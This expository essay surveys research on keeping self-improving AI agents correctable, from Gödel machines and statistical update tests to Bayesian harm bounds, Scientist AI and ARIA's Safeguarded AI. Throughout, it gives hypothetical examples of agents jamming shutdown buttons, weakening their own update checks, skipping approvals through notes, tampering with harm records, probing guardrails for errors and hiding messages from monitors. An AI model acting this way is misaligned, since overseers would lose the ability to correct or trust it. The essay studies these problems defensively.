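In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. One part of the program works on its task while another searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program, the environment and the utility function. When the search finds a proof that a rewrite would bring more expected utility than continuing to search, the machine makes the rewrite. It may rewrite any part of itself,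 including the part that searches for proofs.

If the axioms are true, this check prevents the machine from damaging its goal by accident, but it does not make the machine corrigible. In the first example, leaving the shutdown button alone was worth 5 to the delivery agent, and jamming it was worth 8.1. A rewrite that makes the agent jam the button provably raises expected utility, so a Gödel machine with that goal would accept it.

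The machine would instead have to prove that each rewrite kept it corrigible, and nobody can yet state that condition precisely enough to prove it. Nayebi showed that no program can decide, for every possible rewrite, whether the condition holds. A machine that rejected every rewrite it could not prove corrigible would still be safe, but it might reject nearly all of them. Researchers who build programs that rewrite their own code have dropped the requirement for proof. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) note that these systems improve their benchmark scores without having to prove anything.

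### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Proof is also difficult when an agent wants to approve a successor more intelligent than itself. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) discusses how it could do so. The agent can't predict each of the successor's actions, since that would take the successor's intelligence, so it has to establish that the successor's reasoning is reliable in general.

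Suppose the agent acts only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants its successor to follow the same rule, and reasons as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will be safe.

The agent can't, in general, prove step 2 in T. In 1955, Martin Löb proved that if a system like T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", it can also prove P. The agent can therefore prove step 2 only for actions that it can already prove safe. If it could prove step 2 for every action, T would prove that every action was safe, including the dangerous ones.

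The agent could give its successor a weaker system whose reliability T can prove. But the successor would have to give its own successor an even weaker one. After enough generations, the agents might be unable to prove anything useful.

The difficulty an agent has in certifying a successor that reasons exactly as it does may matter less for corrigibility than for self-improvement in general. A separate checker could certify every generation using a stronger logical system than any of the agents use, because it never has to prove its own reasoning sound. People would also still decide whether to accept each change. But even a separate checker would need a precise condition to prove, and the hardest parts of corrigibility still lack one.

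### Testing each update

Developers who can't prove that an update is safe may still be able to limit the chance that it is unsafe. Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a framework for this that they call Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, where anything up to 0 is acceptable, and a tolerated risk δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

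P(g(new model) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

A typical Seldonian algorithm uses one part of its data to choose a candidate model and the rest to calculate an upper limit on g that holds with confidence 1 − δ. If this limit is no higher than 0, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it has found no solution, which counts as acceptable behaviour. Developers of a learning agent could keep the old version in use whenever this happened.

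Thomas and colleagues applied the method to predicting students' grades without treating men and women unequally, and to adjusting insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes. In their experiments, it prevented undesirable behaviour that standard algorithms produced. The safety test depends only on a model's behaviour, so developers could use it with neural networks as well as with simpler learners.

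For shutdown, g could be the agent's failure rate minus 0.001. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 0.001 has a 0.999ⁿ chance of completing n independent trials without a failure, which is about 5% when n is 3,000. This is why 3,000 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001.

That confidence applies to a single update. If developers tested 100 updates this way, and every candidate failed exactly once in a thousand trials, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. To keep the total risk at 5%, they can allow each update a risk of 0.05/100 = 0.0005, which requires

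n ≈ ln(1/0.0005) / 0.001 ≈ 7,600 clean trials for each update.

The number of clean trials required grows slowly after that. If the series of updates has no planned end, developers could allow update number k a risk of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). The total risk then stays below 5% however long the series runs, and even the millionth update would need only about 30,600 clean trials.

A strict test also rejects some good updates. An agent that fails once in 10,000 trials on average is ten times better than the limit requires, but it has a 53% chance of failing at least once in 7,600 trials. Developers could permit a few failures, but they would then need more trials to reach the same confidence.

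All these figures assume that the tests resemble the agent's actual work. Suppose the agent never fails in ordinary situations, but 1% of its work is of a kind the tests left out, and there it ignores 20% of requests to stop. It could pass any number of tests, yet its true failure rate would be 0.2%, twice the limit. Learning can create such a gap by making an agent so capable that people give it new kinds of work. The figures also assume that the trials are new to the agent.

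An agent that learns by writing notes is particularly hard to test, because every note can change its behaviour and developers would not run 7,600 trials before accepting each one. They could hold the notes back and test a week's worth together, but the agent would lose much of the benefit of learning on the job.

### Keeping the set of possible models bounded

Some changes affect what an agent can learn later. Wang and colleagues study when the usual statistical guarantees still hold for a learner that keeps modifying itself.

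Their answer depends on capacity, which they measure as the largest number of cases that a family of models can sort into two groups in every possible way. Suppose a model labels points on a line as positive or negative, according to the sign of a polynomial of degree d. This family of models has a capacity of d + 1. With degree 9, it can reproduce any set of labels for ten points, including random ones, so a perfect fit to ten examples is no evidence that the model will label the next one correctly. An agent that raises the degree whenever this improves its fit can end up with a family too flexible for its data, even though each change looked sensible.

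Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps its learning guarantee if and only if the set of all models it could ever reach has bounded capacity. The guarantee is that enough examples, whatever their source, will bring the learner close to the best model available. Limiting the capacity of each family of models separately is not enough, because a family that contains a single model has a capacity of 0, but an agent that can move freely between such families might reach any model.

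They propose two gates for each change:

- **Validation:** the error on separate data must fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for sampling error and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having.
- **Capacity:** the new family must lie within a larger one that the developers fixed before looking at the separate data, with a capacity of at most K.

With high probability, every change that passes both gates then reduces the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 20%, the best available model has an error of 5%, and τ is one percentage point, at most 15 changes can pass.

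The sampling allowance ε is roughly proportional to √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of separate examples and δ is the chance that the allowance proves too small. With a constant of proportionality of 1, a δ of 5%, a capacity K of 100 and 10,000 examples, ε is about 0.10, so a change would have to reduce the measured error by more than 20 percentage points to pass. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take about a million examples.

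A neural network's capacity grows at least roughly in proportion to its number of weights, so for a network with billions of weights the bound is useless in practice. A learner with a small, fixed family of models could get a meaningful guarantee from the same data, which is an advantage over deep learning if it can perform the task. Wang and colleagues accept that deep learning often works far better than these worst-case bounds predict, so a large network may learn well without the guarantee.

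The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent and come from a source that doesn't change. An agent that acts in the world violates this assumption because its actions influence what it sees next. Wang and colleagues show that self-modification can increase capacity without limit, but they assume that the agent's utility function directly rewards extra capacity. They don't claim that this would happen with every self-improving agent.

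### Agents that stop responding to correction

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, apply this work to corrigibility. They argue that an agent can stop responding to correction without ever wanting to resist it, and they call this structural incorrigibility. For example, an agent might adjust itself in response to both task rewards and human corrections, but keep making edits that reduce the weight it gives to the corrections. If each edit halved that weight, ten edits would leave a correction with less than a thousandth of its original effect. The agent would still accept every correction and might still do its task well.

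Excess capacity could produce a similar result. An agent with far more capacity than it needs to fit its developers' corrections can treat each correction as a special case. If the developers tell it not to delete ten particular logs, it might keep those ten and go on deleting others.

The theorem supports only part of this argument. It concerns families of models that grow too large, but an agent may give less weight to corrections without changing its family of models. An agent that reduced itself to a single unchangeable model would have a capacity of 0 and satisfy the theorem, yet no correction could change it. The agent therefore needs a minimum level of responsiveness as well as a limit on capacity. Wang and colleagues propose such a minimum, which they call a learnability floor, and would reject any edit that takes the agent below it.

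The experiment by Wang and colleagues adds little. They trained two versions of a small classifier on artificial data, one for a set amount of training and the other for 2.4 times that amount, then gave both the same correction. Before the correction, the two were about equally accurate, at 91.7% and 91.5%. It improved accuracy on new cases by 0.50 percentage points in the version with less training and 0.44 in the other, but the reported spreads were 0.39 and 0.33, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Neither classifier modified itself, and Wang and colleagues describe the study as a toy illustration. They also cite a 2024 paper by Dohare and colleagues on deep networks that gradually lose the ability to learn from new experience. That paper is better evidence that responsiveness can decline, although its networks were not modifying themselves either.

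The tests Wang and colleagues suggest may be more useful than the theory behind them. Before accepting an update, developers could give a copy of the updated agent a fixed set of corrections and measure how much its behaviour changes, including in cases the corrections did not mention. They could also check whether the copy can unlearn a chosen behaviour from a limited number of examples. Ordinary tests of obedience do not measure this. However, these tests would show only that correction works when it reaches the agent, and an agent in use might block it.

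### Who controls the check

An agent that benefits from a change also benefits from weakening the check that would block it. The guarantees in both papers by Wang and colleagues hold only if the agent cannot weaken the check. If the agent is allowed to modify the check, those modifications need a check of their own, and so on. Wang and colleagues say they have not solved this regress. Developers can stop the regress by putting the check somewhere the agent cannot access, such as a separate computer whose operators approve each update. This would work equally well whether or not the agent used deep learning.

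But a separate check covers only the changes that reach it. The purchasing agent that wrote a note about skipping approval for urgent orders had changed its future behaviour without touching its weights, so developers who checked only new weights would have missed it. An agent with internet access could also store its conclusions on another company's computers. People who make the final decision will probably rely on the agent's own explanation of a complicated change, so their approval is a weak safeguard unless the agent is already honest with them.

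## Learners that keep explicit track of their uncertainty

Passing a test is weak evidence of how an agent will behave after it learns something new. To guarantee its behaviour through every future update, developers would have to know in advance how it will respond to whatever it observes. Nobody can work this out for a large neural network, but a Bayesian learner updates its beliefs by a fixed formula, so mathematicians can prove theorems that cover everything it might learn.

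### How a Bayesian learner updates

A neural network stores what it has learned in one set of weights. A Bayesian learner keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and gives each one a probability. When it observes something, it multiplies each probability by how likely that hypothesis made the observation, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(hypothesis | data) ∝ P(hypothesis) × P(data | hypothesis)

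The probability before any data is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior.

Suppose a maintenance agent is deciding whether to delete some old log files. It starts with a prior of one third on each of three hypotheses: nobody needs the files (A), the accountants need them (B), or the developers use them to check on the agent (C). The agent then sees that nobody opens the files for a month, which had a probability of 0.9 under A, 0.45 under B and 0.15 under C. The posteriors are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

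This rule changes only probabilities. It can't alter the agent's goal, which the designers keep elsewhere, and it doesn't change what each hypothesis means.

The main weakness of these learners is that they need the true hypothesis to be among those they consider. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a learner that watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, a bias towards heads and an equal bias towards tails. If the two hypotheses put the chance of heads at 60% and 40%, the learner will be 98% sure that the coin favours heads once it has seen ten more heads than tails. A fair coin will eventually produce that surplus, and later an equal surplus of tails, so the learner will keep swinging between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

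### A cautious decision over three hypotheses

The maintenance agent's developers want to block any action with more than a 10% chance of causing harm. The three hypotheses make different predictions about deleting the files.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A: nobody needs the files | 0.6 | 1% |
| B: the accountants need them | 0.3 | 5% |
| C: the developers need them to check the agent | 0.1 | 40% |

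The probability-weighted average is 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 6.1%, so an agent that relied on it would delete the files. But if C is true, the chance of harm is 40%. The agent could instead rely on the most alarming hypothesis on its list, but if the list is long enough, some hypothesis will predict disaster from almost any action.

Bengio and colleagues propose listening only to hypotheses that remain plausible. The learner ranks its hypotheses by probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. They prove that if α is smaller than δ times the true hypothesis's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action,

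true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm that any kept hypothesis predicts.

With α = 0.01, the agent keeps all three hypotheses and leaves the files alone. After two more months in which nobody opens them, the posteriors are 0.885, 0.111 and 0.004. The agent then drops C, which leaves 5% as the highest prediction, so it may delete the files. If C were true, three such months in a row would have had a probability of 0.15³, or about 0.3%. The theorem allows a higher probability of error, limiting the chance of ever dropping the true hypothesis to about 3% when its prior is one third.

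The proof relies on the fact that evidence seldom counts heavily against the true hypothesis. If that hypothesis is on the list, the inverse of its posterior probability does not rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare this inverse to a share price from which no investor can expect to profit. Such a price has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever rising twentyfold, so the probability of the true hypothesis has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its prior value.

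The theorem's bound holds "at every moment", which matters for an agent that keeps learning because the bound covers every later update without any new test. Developers who test a neural network need thousands of clean trials for each update.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations. The learner can use the single hypothesis with the largest product of probability and predicted harm, and that hypothesis's prediction will eventually be at least as high as the true chance of harm. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. In the example, the learner would use C after one month, but after two months it would use B and estimate a 5% chance of harm, even if the true chance were 40%. An agent's observations are also rarely independent, since they depend on what it does.

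### The cost of caution

Bengio and colleagues tried these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent earned whatever an arm paid, but a payout above a threshold made the machine explode and ended the game. They chose this to represent cases where the most profitable action is also dangerous. Ten hidden yes-or-no values determined the payouts, so the agent had 1,024 hypotheses to consider.

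Over 10,000 games, an agent with α close to 0 rejected almost every arm, so it rarely exploded and earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few arms and often exploded. Between these extremes, it did about as well as an agent that used the weighted average. The guarantee applies only when α is close to 0, because with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005.

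The bound also covers only one action at a time. If an agent pulls an arm 25 times and each pull has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. An agent that takes thousands of actions would need a far lower threshold, which would make it reject even more actions.

### Harm and corrigibility

This bound covers only what the developers define as harm. If they include only injuries and financial losses, the agent could satisfy the bound while misleading them about everything else. They could extend the bound to corrigibility by counting any obstruction of their corrections as harm, but the learner would then need evidence about what obstruction is.

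That evidence could also be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses, one that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when the recording equipment records it. No observation can distinguish them until the equipment fails. After that, the data will favour the hypothesis about the recordings, and the agent may learn that harm doesn't matter if nobody records it. A small α makes the agent keep considering both hypotheses until the first failure. The agent can then avoid tampering with the equipment, provided that the hypothesis about real harm predicts that tampering is harmful.

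None of the proofs cover a neural network that imitates a Bayesian learner. The formula requires a calculation for every hypothesis, which is impossible for any list of hypotheses rich enough to describe the real world. Bengio and colleagues expect developers to train a network to estimate the posteriors instead. They list the effect of the network's errors as an open problem, and also ask how to stop the agent from learning to exploit them. Such a network might give C a probability of 0.001 when the correct figure is 0.1, and the theorem does not account for that mistake.

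### Agents that assume the worst

A guardrail rejects bad actions, but an agent can also build caution into its choice of action. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that considers its most probable world models until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among them:

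π = argmax over π of [ min over ν in M_β of V(π, ν) ]

Here M_β is the set of world models under consideration, and V(π, ν) is the future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that policy π would earn if world model ν were true.

Suppose deleting the log files is worth 0.9 under A, 0.8 under B and 0.1 under C, while keeping them is worth 0.5 under all three. With β = 0.8, the agent considers only A and B, so the worst case for deletion is 0.8 and the agent deletes the files. With β = 0.95, it also considers C, so the worst case falls to 0.1 and the agent keeps them.

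An agent this cautious would seldom try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person. At each step, the agent samples a world model from its posterior and predicts what the mentor would achieve in that world. It defers to the mentor if the predicted value exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin between 0 and 2. If the agent is sure that the mentor would delete the files, it will defer about 17% of the time. It also defers whenever its own worst case is 0.

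Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero. Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior of the true world model. The number c compares w with the prior of an altered copy, which matches the true world until E happens and then gives no reward ever again. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish the copy from the truth. An agent pessimistic enough to keep considering the copy will therefore see a worst case of zero in causing E, and will do something else or ask its mentor.

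The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which would in practice raise the agent's confidence in the true model.

This theorem comes closer to corrigibility than a bound on harm does, because E can be any event that a program can recognise within certain time and memory limits. E could be "the agent disables its off switch" or "the agent carries on after a request to stop", and nobody would have to define it for the agent. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that its mentor would never take, so if the mentor always obeys requests to stop, the agent probably will too.

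The protection covers only unprecedented events. If a mentor once switches off the monitoring for maintenance, the theorem no longer covers switching it off in general, though it still covers doing so for a new reason. Pessimism may also discourage the agent from being actively corrigible, since helping the developers with a new kind of correction is unprecedented too. The agent defers to its mentor, but it decides when to ask, and it asks less and less often.

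A pessimistic agent doesn't simply copy its mentor either. Cohen and Hutter imagine a mentor who chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns more. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Its overall pattern of choices therefore differs from the mentor's, even though the mentor might have made any one of them.

The theorem assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list, and Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the method is computationally practical only for very simple lists. They hope that workable approximations will keep the benefits. One approximation would be to train ten neural networks and act on the most pessimistic prediction. But the proof depends on a model that predicts ruin after an event nobody has seen, and ordinary training would not lead any of the ten networks to predict that.

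### Agents with nothing to gain from power

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent designed to have no incentive to seek power. The agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), is "boxed" because its designers seal it off from the outside world while it works, and "myopic" because it seeks only the reward in the current episode. Power outside the box is useless to the agent if nothing it gains there can reach it before the episode ends.

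"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" claims that its agent, BoMAI, becomes indifferent to power in the outside world in the limit of endless learning. This would remove an important reason to resist correction, since the agent wouldn't need to protect its position beyond the current episode. Such indifference wouldn't guarantee corrigibility, because the agent might still manipulate the person it is talking to if that earned reward before the episode ended. A result in the limit also doesn't cover the early stages of learning, when the agent's beliefs are least accurate.

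BoMAI's algorithm is well defined, but no computer could run it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter hope that designers will add the same features to more practical systems and analyze those systems afresh. An engineer could isolate a neural network and train it on short episodes today, but would have no proof that the network was optimizing only for the current episode.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wants to avoid building an agent at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with Cohen and others, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without goals of its own. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it.

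According to LawZero, agency depends on intelligence, goals and the means to act. The Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have as little as possible of the other two. Its generator would propose ideas, and its neutral estimator would judge how likely they are to be true.

Two features of its training should keep it from developing goals. The first is contextualisation, which separates facts from claims about facts. An ordinary language model learns from the sentence "these logs are safe to delete" in much the same way whether the sentence is true, mistaken or a lie. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) describes a process that rewrites the training data so that verified facts have a different syntax from things people have said. Developers could then ask what the system believes, instead of what a person would probably say. Bengio thinks such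 a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie.

The other feature is consequence invariance, which means that training gives the system no feedback about the effects of its predictions. Suppose a system predicts that a bank will fail, and the bank does fail because customers hear the prediction and withdraw their money. If training rewarded the system for being right, it might learn to make self-fulfilling predictions, which would be a way of acting on the world.

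Bengio has also argued formally that a predictor trained in this way can honestly predict agents and their actions without becoming an agent. The argument concerns a predictor that approximates the Bayesian posterior. Experiments would have to show whether training a real neural network comes close enough to that posterior.

LawZero's research list consists of the 2025 paper, a non-technical overview and an experiment on existing language models. In the experiment, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their activations, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because a model might use such signs to recognise that it is in training, but the experiment doesn't test the Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help it train and evaluate the design's core components. Bengio had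 told Fortune (2026) in January that he was "very confident" about building AI without hidden goals, but LawZero lists no finished system that would show whether he is right.

### What returns when a predictor guides an agent

Removing agency mostly removes the need for corrigibility, because a system without goals has no reason to resist being retrained or switched off. But a system that only makes predictions wouldn't report a broken safety measure unless asked, and it wouldn't deliver parcels or maintain servers. People who want that work done will connect the predictor to a system that acts.

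They could do this by writing a short program that queries the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then takes that action. Together, the program and the predictor form an agent. If the goal were to deliver as many parcels as possible, an accurate predictor would show that jamming the shutdown button increases the expected number of deliveries, and the program would jam it. The incentive to resist shutdown would return, even though the predictor has no goals of its own.

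LawZero plans to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for separate agents. These agents could still be neural networks that become less corrigible as they learn, and the guardrail would have to catch any bad actions that resulted. It could screen for loss of corrigibility as well as for harm if developers asked it how likely each action was to make the agent harder to correct. An honest answer would be valuable, but the Scientist AI would have to understand what "harder to correct" means in cases like subtle persuasion.

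An agent trying to get past the guardrail can also search for harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. Suppose the guardrail approves one harmful action in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that tries 10,000 variations of a harmful plan then has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes. A guardrail that is accurate on ordinary requests may be much less reliable against an agent that has learned to look for its errors.

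*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a more general objection. Its theorems imply that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to an agent more powerful than itself. The paper also asks why anyone would still use the untrusted agent if the Scientist AI were equally capable. One possible answer is that the Scientist AI is designed not to act, so a separate agent is needed for that. But safety then depends on the trusted predictor remaining as capable as the agents it supervises.

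### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader framework that can include Bayesian learners. A guaranteed safe system has three components. A world model describes how the system could affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification, but it can leave out other details. Where possible, it should err on the side of caution.

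Each component can be more or less rigorous:

- **World model.** At the lower end, a learned model predicts events without any known limit on its errors. A Bayesian learner improves on this by keeping many hypotheses. More demanding still are explicit models of cause and effect, and at the top are simplified models that provably follow from the laws of physics.
- **Specification.** An engineer can state precisely that a program must never write to another program's memory. A limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing is harder to state, because somebody must define harm. Bengio and colleagues would allow a description in ordinary language and treat its possible meanings as further hypotheses.
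- **Verifier.** It may offer a guarantee that holds only in the limit, a bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that a computer can check line by line.

A high level in one component doesn't make up for a low level in another. For example, a flawless proof about an inaccurate world model may be less useful than a rough probability estimate based on an accurate one.

A single proof could cover an agent that keeps learning if the proof relied only on parts that stay fixed. Engineers can arrange this by adding a monitor and a simple backup controller. If the monitor always switches to the backup before the system leaves a safe region, the main controller can keep learning without affecting the proof. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes letting the world model learn too, while the agent builds a symbolic version of it that a verifier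 can analyse. The paper cites work in which deep networks learned models whose error can be measured, but presents the full combination as a vision for future research.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David "davidad" Dalrymple designed the programme and initially ran it. Its original aim, when it began in 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine research teams were to work on quantitative guarantees.

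The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped selecting a team for the programme's machine-learning work because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon be available anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the existing projects will run to completion.

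In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The tools are meant to help large numbers of AI agents write software and designs, along with proofs that the software and designs are correct. Cybersecurity is the first application. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight projects with a combined £22 million, and the programme is due to end in 2027.

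As a result, work that began partly as an attempt to guarantee the behaviour of AI agents now mainly uses such agents to guarantee other things. Neural networks search for proofs, and a small, trusted program checks them. This division of labour is sensible because a proof that passes the check is valid even if the network that found it is unreliable. But it guarantees only what the agent produces, and the agent itself may be no more corrigible than before.

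ARIA reports no finished system that combines all three components to guarantee an AI agent's behaviour in the physical world. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the process, and is still developing applications with industrial partners. The best demonstration that Ammann cites is from an earlier programme at the US defence research agency DARPA. The programme used formally verified software that did not learn, including a small operating-system core called seL4. This software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of which was a helicopter that could carry a crew.

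### The limits of formal verification

A proof about software can be precise because the code defines what the program does, but a proof about a physical system, such as a city or a power grid, applies to a model that people have made of it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research priority but describes them as still "challenging to construct". Suppose a proof shows that a robot arm never comes within a metre of a person, assuming that its camera locates people to within five centimetres. If dust covers the lens, that assumption may no longer hold, and the arm could hit someone even though the proof is still valid.

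Ammann accepts much of this. She writes that as machines take over proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must examine carefully. She proposes monitors that check whether new observations still fit the model. Such a monitor might detect the dusty lens, but only after the observations had stopped fitting the model, which could be too late.

Size is another obstacle. Ammann notes that the effort of proving software correct has historically scaled badly with the system's size, and that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. She hopes that AI will reduce the effort and that "neural certificates" will help verify the controllers. Such a certificate might assign a number to every state of the grid. If the number always falls until the grid reaches a stable state, the grid will settle there. A network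 can learn this function, and checking it is far easier than finding it. But the check still relies on a model of the grid, and it would have to be repeated if the controller's weights changed.

The lack of a specification for corrigibility is still a bigger problem than the difficulty of proving that an agent meets one, so verification is more promising for the systems around an agent than for the agent itself. Some of ARIA's new projects concern the containment of AI agents, and a verified operating system might guarantee that a stop signal halts an agent's program whatever its network has learned. That would secure an important part of shutdownability on machines that run the verified system, as long as the hardware worked and the agent hadn't persuaded anyone not to send the signal.

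## Whether other architectures are easier to read

Nobody can yet define corrigibility precisely enough to prove that an agent has it. But people who could read what an agent had learned might not need a complete definition, just as a programmer can notice that a password check has been deleted without being able to define secure software. They could look for whatever makes the agent defer to its principal, then check after each update that it still works.

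Supporters of alternatives to deep learning often argue that people can constrain whatever they have written or can read. If a programmer wrote the rule that makes an agent stop, she knows where it is, so she can lock it, test it separately, or reject an update that changes it. She couldn't do this if the rule were spread across billions of weights. The argument works only if people can still read the system after it has learned, and if the parts they can read control its behaviour.

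### Three routes to transparency

In the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that developers can't safely test whether a powerful agent would refuse a real chance to seize control, because a failed test could be catastrophic. They have to predict this from how the agent behaves in harmless situations. Carlsmith thinks this evidence can be very strong, since developers can test an AI far more thoroughly than anyone can test a person. The evidence is weakest for an agent that behaves well in order to pass the tests, so transparency into the agent's reasoning would help most in that case.

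One way to make an agent easier to read is to build it from opaque parts that communicate in readable text, an approach Carlsmith discusses under the name "open agency". Similarly, an auditor can read a corporation's memos without being able to read its employees' brains. The method fails if the messages don't give the real reasons for decisions. The parts might hide messages in ordinary-looking text, or coordinate without messages by working out how the other parts will reason. Carlsmith suggests using parts too simple to plot, or paraphrasing their messages to remove hidden codes. He expects such agents to be less efficient, because an agent may work faster if its reasoning doesn't have to be readable.

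Developers could instead study a trained network until they understand how it works, which is the aim of interpretability research. Carlsmith doubts that anyone can soon do this thoroughly enough to be confident they've missed nothing important. More research might never be enough, because a very capable system might use concepts that people can't grasp, and some of what a network computes may have no explanation much shorter than the network itself.

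The remaining route is a new paradigm in which people build AI more like ordinary software. They would design each part, so they would not have to work out afterwards what it does. Carlsmith considers this the most speculative of the three routes, since no other paradigm is close to being as powerful as current machine learning.

The argument from design also applies only to what the designers wrote. Engineers write a neural network's training program and understand it well, but they do not write the weights it produces. Any new paradigm in which the AI learns will also have parts that its designers did not write, so its safety advantage depends on how much of the system people can read after learning ends.

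### How programs learn

A symbolic learner searches for a program that fits its examples. Suppose its language has two operations, "add one" and "double", and the examples pair 1 with 4, 2 with 6 and 5 with 12. The search would find "add one, then double". People can read the language before the learner starts and the program after it finishes. But the number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length, which makes the search difficult.

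A probabilistic program describes how data might have come about, leaving certain quantities unknown. For example, a programmer might write that customers cancel more often when deliveries are late, without saying how much more often. The learner uses Bayes' rule to estimate the missing number. Every number still has a stated role after learning if the programmer has fixed the structure, but a learner that also has to learn the structure will create variables that nobody has named.

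Neurosymbolic systems combine readable programs with neural networks. *HOUDINI* (Valkov, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2018) describes one that builds up a library of functions as it learns a series of tasks. For each task, it searches for short programs that combine functions from the library, and uses gradient descent to train any new networks they contain. It keeps the program with the lowest error on separate data. Every function has a type that specifies what kind of data it accepts and returns, so the search can skip programs that combine incompatible data, such as one that adds a photograph to a list. In one counting task, types reduced the number of candidate programs of a certain size from 6,474,938 to 175.

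After each task, HOUDINI adds the winning program's networks to the library and freezes their weights, so later tasks can't overwrite them. In one series, it learned to find the cheapest path across a grid of handwritten digits, where each digit determined the cost of crossing its square. It then faced a similar grid of speed-limit signs, for which the best program was

conv_g¹⁰(lib.nn_gs2_3) ∘ map_g(nn_gs2_8 ∘ nn_gs2_9).

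The program runs from right to left. Two new networks turn every image into numbers, then a function from the library updates each square ten times, using the squares next to it. Bellman–Ford, a standard method for finding shortest paths, has the same structure. It repeatedly replaces each square's distance with the distance through a neighbour, if that is shorter.

A reader can learn a lot from this about how the system solves the problem, but the function lib.nn_gs2_3 is a neural network, and its weights are as opaque as any other network's. Valkov and colleagues inferred that it approximates the Bellman–Ford update because of its place in the program and how well it worked on both grids. The readable structure also didn't always improve performance. Compared with a network that reused earlier weights in the usual way, HOUDINI had a lower typical error in path cost for digits (1.50 against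 1.76) but a higher one for speed-limit signs (3.31 against 2.08).

HOUDINI's tasks had nothing to do with corrigibility, but a similar library could contain a frozen function that determines whether the agent stops. Later learning couldn't change that function's weights, but the search would select a program that doesn't use the function if this reduced the error. Developers could see that the function was missing and reject the program, which is an advantage over an ordinary network. They would find it much harder to tell whether the new networks that supply the function's input still pass on every request to stop.

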